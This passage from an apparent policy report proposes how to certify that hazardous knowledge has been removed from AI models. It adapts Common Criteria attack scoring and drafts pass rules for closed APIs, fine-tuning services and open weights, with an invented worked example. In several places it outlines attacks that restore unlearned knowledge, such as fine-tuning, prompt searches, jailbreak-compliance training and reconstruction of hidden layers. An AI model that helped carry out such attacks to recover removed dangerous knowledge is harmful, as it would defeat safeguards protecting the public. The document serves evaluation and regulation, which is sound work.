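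The European Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so the person making it should take on the duties. This implies that a provider can foresee at least some smaller modifications and should consider them before release. An attack costing $80 or even $1 million would then be the original provider's concern. This is a good argument for testing open-weight models against fine-tuning, although the Commission doesn't draw that conclusion in its guidelines.

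A footnote in the Commission's guidelines suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or someone else has modified a model. This could matter for fine-tuning services, where the customer chooses the data but the provider trains and hosts the tuned copy. If the Commission treated the provider as having made the modification, the copy would remain part of the original model's lifecycle, and the provider's duties would continue to apply to it. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes another Commission FAQ that also links responsibility to the degree of modification and to operational control.

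These rules divide responsibility differently from the three-level argument. A fine-tuning provider may be responsible for what its customers produce, and it can still withdraw their copies. The developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate what others will do, but loses control of the copies once it publishes the weights. Someone who restores the removed knowledge may have no duties as a provider, although other laws could apply to any harm they cause.

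### Rules that depend more on size or capability

Elsewhere in the AI Act, releasing a model openly can reduce a developer's duties. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare certain technical documents or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The European Commission explains that open models support research and that publishing their weights and design already provides transparency. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, for which openness affects the provider's duties mainly through the risk assessment.

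Removing hazardous knowledge would not take a model out of the systemic-risk category either, because the guidelines do not accept risk reduction as a reason to exempt a highly capable model. A removal certificate could still support the developer's claim that the remaining risks are acceptable, but the developer would have to keep assessing them.

US state laws also make few distinctions based on how developers release models. New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws on the safety of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and places its fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both thresholds are the same for open and closed models. The form of access matters mainly for security, because large developers must publish a framework that covers how they protect "unreleased"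 weights. As in the EU Code, that protection is no longer relevant once the weights are public. SB 53 doesn't specify how much fine-tuning an open model must withstand.

Developers' own frameworks also usually start from capability, as with OpenAI's "High" level in biology and Google DeepMind's recommended security levels. The EU Code reinforces this by requiring risk tiers based on what a model can do. Access then affects which safeguards the developer chooses.

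A capability tier can still account for access if the developer measures capability after applying the attacks that a release would allow, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testing only the version it planned to release would have shown only what the model could do for users who did not try to modify it.

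## How could a graded certificate be written?

A graded certificate would need numbers that the EU and NIST texts leave out, including a pass mark and an attack budget for each deployment mode. Computer security has a scheme that grades products by the attackers they can resist, and parts of it would suit AI models.

### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products such as smartcards and payment terminals. Evaluators look for attacks that work and score how hard each one is. The scheme's manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), assigns points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge of the product, the opportunity to access it, and the equipment needed. The easiest successful attack limits which of five levels the product can reach. An attack that scores fewer than 10 points rules out all five,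 while one that scores 25 or more rules out none.

One example in the manual is a terminal that protects accounts with short number codes. The shortest allowed codes have 5,026 possible values, and a lockout limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so guessing a code takes 42 hours on average. An amateur with ordinary equipment could do it, so the attack scores 1 point and the terminal fails.

The table below applies the same scoring to an open-weight model, with rough scores for a fine-tuning attack like the one O'Brien and colleagues ran. It compares an attacker who already has suitable training text with one who needs an expert and four months to collect it.

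| Factor | Possible points | Attacker has the text | Attacker must collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 19 | Under a day: 0 | Four months: 13 |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Inside knowledge | 0 to 11 | None needed: 0 | None needed: 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 to 10 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | 0 to 9 | Rented AI chip: 4 | Rented AI chip: 4 |
| Total | | 7 | 23 |

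The model fails every level with 7 points and could reach the fourth of five with 23. The model is the same in both columns, so the extra 16 points come only from the scarcity of the text.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, because someone may publish a script that makes repetition easier. It then adds the two scores. For open-weight models, the sum would be misleading, because once someone has restored the removed knowledge, others may only need to download that copy. A certificate should report the two scores separately.

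### What carries over to AI models

Common Criteria evaluators judge a product in the environment where people will use it. If only authorised users can physically reach a device, evaluators may treat a weakness to physical tampering as unexploitable. The same reasoning supports testing a closed model only against prompts, as long as its weights stay secure.

Evaluators also record "residual vulnerabilities", weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than those the certificate covers could exploit. A product can pass despite having them. A closed model that resists prompts but not fine-tuning has such a weakness, and its certificate should disclose it.

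The EU's version of the scheme adds rules about the certificate itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (European Commission, 2024) normally limits a certificate to five years and bars developers from assessing their own products. It also requires every product a developer sells under the certificate to be strictly identical to the certified one. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (European Commission, 2025), requires a public report that states the assumptions about how people will deploy the product and describes relevant threats the product doesn't counter. A removal certificate could adopt all of these rules, although five years is too long when attacks become cheaper so quickly.

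The points are harder to reuse. The manual describes its own values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. Smartcards have a separate scale, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, replaced with a new version after 20 months.

O'Donoghue (2026) argues in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that even the smartcard scale fits software badly. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices. The scale concentrates on physical attacks on products that developers rarely update, whereas connected devices receive frequent patches and attackers can reach many of them remotely. It also takes little account of attacks that combine several weaknesses. O'Donoghue's example is an attack on a phone's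 secure area that needed four vulnerabilities, each worth only 6 to 8 points to find.

These problems apply to language models too. O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new factor in estimating how long an attack takes. If an agent can do an expert's work overnight, points for time and expertise will soon be out of date. Queries, training tokens and calculations are more stable units for a budget.

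Unlike a Common Criteria evaluation, a removal test also needs a reference model, because an attacker can reteach a model published biology but can't supply the secret key that a smartcard protects.

### A draft standard

The draft below covers the model with the provider's filters and screening switched off. Its numerical limits are placeholders that a regulator would have to replace.

| | Closed API | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
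|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted attacks | Any text, using every API feature on sale | All API attacks, before and after training with any method and settings on sale | All attacks in the other two columns, plus any training, pruning, merging, quantisation or change to activations |
| Budget | 1,000 queries per question | The most training a customer can buy, in tokens and jobs, plus the API budget on each tuned copy tested | Stated amounts of computing and data, at least as large as the fine-tuning budget |
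| Comparison | Reference model under the same search | Reference model after the same training, at several budgets | The same, plus the cost of training or obtaining a comparable model |
| Pass rule | Score of at most 35%, and at most 5 points above the reference model | Both limits hold at every budget tested | Both limits hold at every budget up to the required cost floor |
| Conditions | Weights secured to RAND's Level 3; provider reports suspected theft at once | The same, and provider enforces its training caps across linked accounts | Auditor gets the weights before release; developer publishes the attack results |
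| What ends validity | 12 months, changed weights, a new feature, wider access, theft, or a successful new attack | The same, or a new training method or higher cap | 12 months, changed weights, or a successful attack below the cost floor |

The pass rule has two limits because the 35% mark caps what an attacker can get out of the model, while the 5-point gap detects knowledge that the removal left behind. A model could stay below 35% and still fail because it scores too far above the reference model. It could also match the reference model and fail because both learned the subject easily enough to score above 35%.

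*The Unseen Threat* (2026) supports the choice of comparison. Comparing every possible version of an unlearned model with every possible retrained one is impractical for complex models, so the paper describes comparing only outputs that an attacker might use to tell the two apart. Test scores after the same attack are one such output. If nobody has trained a reference model, the auditor could use Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test instead, and the certificate should disclose the substitution.

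For open weights, a certificate needs more than a good match with the reference model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives an example in which training excludes a dataset completely, yet one step of fine-tuning is enough for recovery. The paper concludes that any guarantee of tamper resistance must also constrain how the attack proceeds. The draft therefore calls for testing actual attacks up to a cost floor, however the developer removed the knowledge.

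### Why each level repeats the tests below it

Each access level allows every attack available at the levels below it, but an auditor runs only some of them. Suppose the auditor of an open-weight model tries only fine-tuning and reaches 33%, while an untested prompt would have reached 40%. The model would pass at a mark of 35%, even though anyone could reach 40% without training it.

This happened with a few of the models that Che and colleagues attacked, and Kuo and colleagues defeated two defences against fine-tuning without any training. If $T$ is the set of tests that the auditor actually runs at each level, the standard should therefore require

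$$T_{\text{prompt}}\subset T_{\text{fine-tune}}\subset T_{\text{open}} .$$

The auditor should also repeat the prompt tests on fine-tuned copies, because training may bring back knowledge that only a particular wording reveals. Under a similar rule of thumb in Common Criteria, several weaknesses that each look minor may together justify a lower rating than any of them would alone.

Each level also needs more than one attack of each type. The most severe attack in TamperBench, the benchmark from Hossain and colleagues, used fine-tuning to teach models to comply with jailbreak prompts. It produced the highest score on 14 of 21 models, so an auditor who ran only that attack would have missed the worst case for the other seven. Raising the allowed loss of general ability from 10% to 20% made several models look more harmful, so a standard that includes such a limit has to set it in advance.

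TamperBench could be a starting point for the written part of the test, because its software records every attack setting and lets other researchers add attacks. If the test used only a fixed list, developers would be tempted to train against it. Common Criteria lets evaluators improvise attacks as they learn about a product, provided they record them in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. It also advises against telling the developer in advance exactly which evidence the evaluator will sample. An auditor could similarly combine a public list of attacks with private attacks and unpublished questions.

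### Testing before access widens

A certificate for a closed API gives no assurance about fine-tuning, because the auditor didn't have to test fine-tuning or count the results against the model. From the day a provider starts selling fine-tuning, customers can use attacks that the certificate doesn't cover, so an auditor has to test the model against those attacks before fine-tuning goes on sale.

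If a model's weights are open, a late test could be useless. The EU Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In that time, people could download a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b nearly 3 million times. The Code's rule on reassessment may allow such a delay.

The EU's Common Criteria rules offer a way to decide which other changes need a new test. The European Commission defines a major change as one that may weaken the assurance in the certificate, and requires a re-evaluation after it. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one. A removal certificate could define a major change more specifically, as one that gives users a new kind of attack, raises their attack budget or alters the weights. Selling token probabilities for the first time or doubling the cap on training data would count as major, but updating a filter that the auditor had switched off for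 the test would not.

The certificate would treat every change to the weights as major because even a routine update could undo much of the unlearning by accident. A single harmless training step did so for most of the methods that Che and colleagues tested. Providers often update their models, so to keep this practical, a provider could run the automated part of the test on each update before switching customers to it, and leave the full audit for larger changes. It could also keep offering the certified version under a fixed name.

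Attacks sometimes improve while the model stays the same. The European Commission provides for reassessing an unchanged product when the threats to it change. The certification body can then confirm the certificate, extend it, narrow its scope or withdraw it. For an open-weight model, withdrawal would only warn people who consult the certificate.

A developer can narrow access to a model without new tests if the certificate already covers the wider form of access. For example, if an open-weight model passed the tests at every level, its developer could offer the same weights through an API and rely on the prompt tests already done.

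### An invented example

Suppose a developer has unlearned hazardous biology from a model called Example-1. An auditor has a reference model of the same size that was never trained on the subject. The auditor gives both models a 2,000-question test with four options per question, and puts the same effort into attacking each model. All the figures are invented.

| Attack | Example-1 | Reference model | Gap |
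|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 26% | 1 point |
| Prompting | 31% | 29% | 2 points |
| Bounded training | 44% | 33% | 11 points |
| Long training | 62% | 58% | 4 points |

Example-1 passes for a closed API. Its 31% is below the 35% mark, and the 2-point gap is within the permitted 5.

The size of the test matters here. If we treat the questions as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

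$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31\times0.69+0.29\times0.71}{2000}}\approx1.4\text{ points} ,$$

and the upper 95% limit for the true gap is about $2+1.645\times1.4$, or 4.4 points. With 1,000 questions, the limit would be 5.4 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out a failing gap. With 112 questions, the number of biology facts in Sondej and Yang's experiment, it would be about 12 points. The standard should therefore apply the 5-point rule to the upper limit instead of the measured gap. Comparing the two models question by question would usually give a more precise estimate.

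Example-1 fails for a fine-tuning service because bounded training, here the most that a customer can buy, raises its score to 44%, which is above the mark and 11 points higher than the reference model's score. The reference model learned much less from the same training data, so most of the difference probably comes from knowledge that unlearning had left in Example-1's weights. The provider could try a better removal method. It could also lower its cap on training and ask the auditor to retest at the new cap, but the certificate would then apply only while that cap stayed in place.

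After long training, the gap falls to 4 points because the reference model has also learned the subject. The smaller gap doesn't qualify Example-1 for open release, since someone with the weights can stop after the bounded training, when Example-1 is 11 points ahead, and avoid paying for the rest. The scores are also far above the 35% mark. If long training costs less than the required floor, even the reference model fails, and the developer would need to make the model harder to train as well as remove the knowledge.

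The failed fine-tuning test also calls for a longer search for prompts before the auditor issues the API certificate. If that search finds nothing above 31%, the certificate might read:

> Example-1, identified by the hash of its weights file, scored at most 31% on the named biology test in a search of 1,000 prompts per question. A reference model scored 29% under the same search. This certificate applies only while users reach the model through the named API and its weights stay secured to Level 3. It expires after 12 months, or earlier if the weights, features or access change. Fine-tuning raised the score to 44%, so the certificate does not cover fine-tuning, published weights or stolen copies. It also does not cover answers that users supply in their prompts.

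### Access that falls between the levels

Some forms of access don't match any of the three columns. The auditor can assign each one to a column based on what its least restricted user can do to the model, whatever the developer calls the release.

Vetting affects who can attack a model, but each level of access still allows the same attacks. Vetted users of an API can send only prompts, so the closed-API tests apply. Approved researchers who receive the weights can modify them freely. One of them may also pass the weights on, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model, so this kind of release needs the open-weight tests. If vetted users get a version that retains the hazardous knowledge, the removal certificate shouldn't cover that version.

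In a staged release, each stage needs its own certificate before it begins. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using a fine-tuning service as a trial for open release would usually not want to restrict the training data, because the trial is meant to show how people might realistically misuse the open model. This is another reason to run the fine-tuning tests without screening the training data.

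A split model keeps some layers on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. The user can change the local layers and so control the activations that reach the server, which in some ways goes beyond fine-tuning access. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the hidden layers or train substitutes for them. Casper and colleagues report that in research on small models, attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions. Nobody yet knows much about how the difficulty changes with the size of the model or the share that stays hidden. Until someone does, the open-weight tests are the safer choice. An auditor could accept a narrower set of tests if rebuilding the hidden layers proved difficult enough.

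Hardware-locked weights run only on particular secure chips. If the lock works, the owner of the device can send prompts but can't copy or change the weights, so the closed-API tests apply. But the provider may not see the prompts and can't easily suspend someone who sends millions of them, so the query budget should be much larger unless the device limits use. The lock needs its own certificate, and Common Criteria would suit it well because the scheme already covers secure chips and similar hardware. If someone breaks the lock, the model becomes open-weight. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to help only in niche applications, partly because it needs specialised equipment.

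They are similarly cautious about publishing encrypted weights that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing tools can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than today's language models have.

Ordinary weights on customers' own computers or phones need the open-weight tests. A contract can forbid a customer to copy or retrain the weights, but it can't stop an employee from leaking them, as happened in the Mistral case. Keeping the weights in a bank's locked server room may be safer than posting them for public download, but the bank's own staff would still have them.

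### Stating what the certificate leaves out

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, give a good example of a narrow guarantee. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small blocks called experts. They froze an existing model and added private experts, which they trained to use software tools. A trusted authorisation system then decided whether each request could reach the private experts or only the public ones, and nothing in the user's prompt could change that decision.

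The guarantee is that an unauthorised request runs no private expert. Huang and Singh tested it in 64 scenarios that included false claims of authority, missing credentials and batches of requests with different permissions. None of the 96 requests that should have been denied reached a private expert. For comparison, they tested an ordinary add-on adapter that could be switched off for unauthorised users. Parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times when it should have been off, which an auditor who checked only the answers could have missed.

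Huang and Singh make no claim that the model lacks the private experts' abilities when they are off. They list several other things that the guarantee doesn't cover:

- abilities already in the public part of the model
- authorised users who pass answers to someone else
- tools connected to the model
- a compromised computer
- information that leaks through timing or memory use

The guarantee was also separate from whether the private experts were useful. On one set of 160 difficult tasks, the model succeeded 14.4% of the time with them and 15.0% without them, but the access control still worked.

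A developer could put virology in private experts and give only vetted biologists access. The guarantee would show that other users couldn't reach those experts, but the public part of the model might contain plenty of virology knowledge anyway. To get a removal certificate for the public version, the developer would still have to pass the draft's tests with the private experts turned off. A model trained with GRAM would have a better chance of passing because GRAM is designed to keep the knowledge out of the shared weights from the start of pretraining.

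A removal certificate needs a list of what it doesn't cover, and documents supplied to the model belong near the top. A closed provider can monitor or block searches for hazardous papers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. Casper and colleagues describe tamper-resistant protection against such searches as an unsolved problem. Removal might still help, because human experts are better than novices at finding technical answers online, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models, so a certificate shouldn't assume this benefit.
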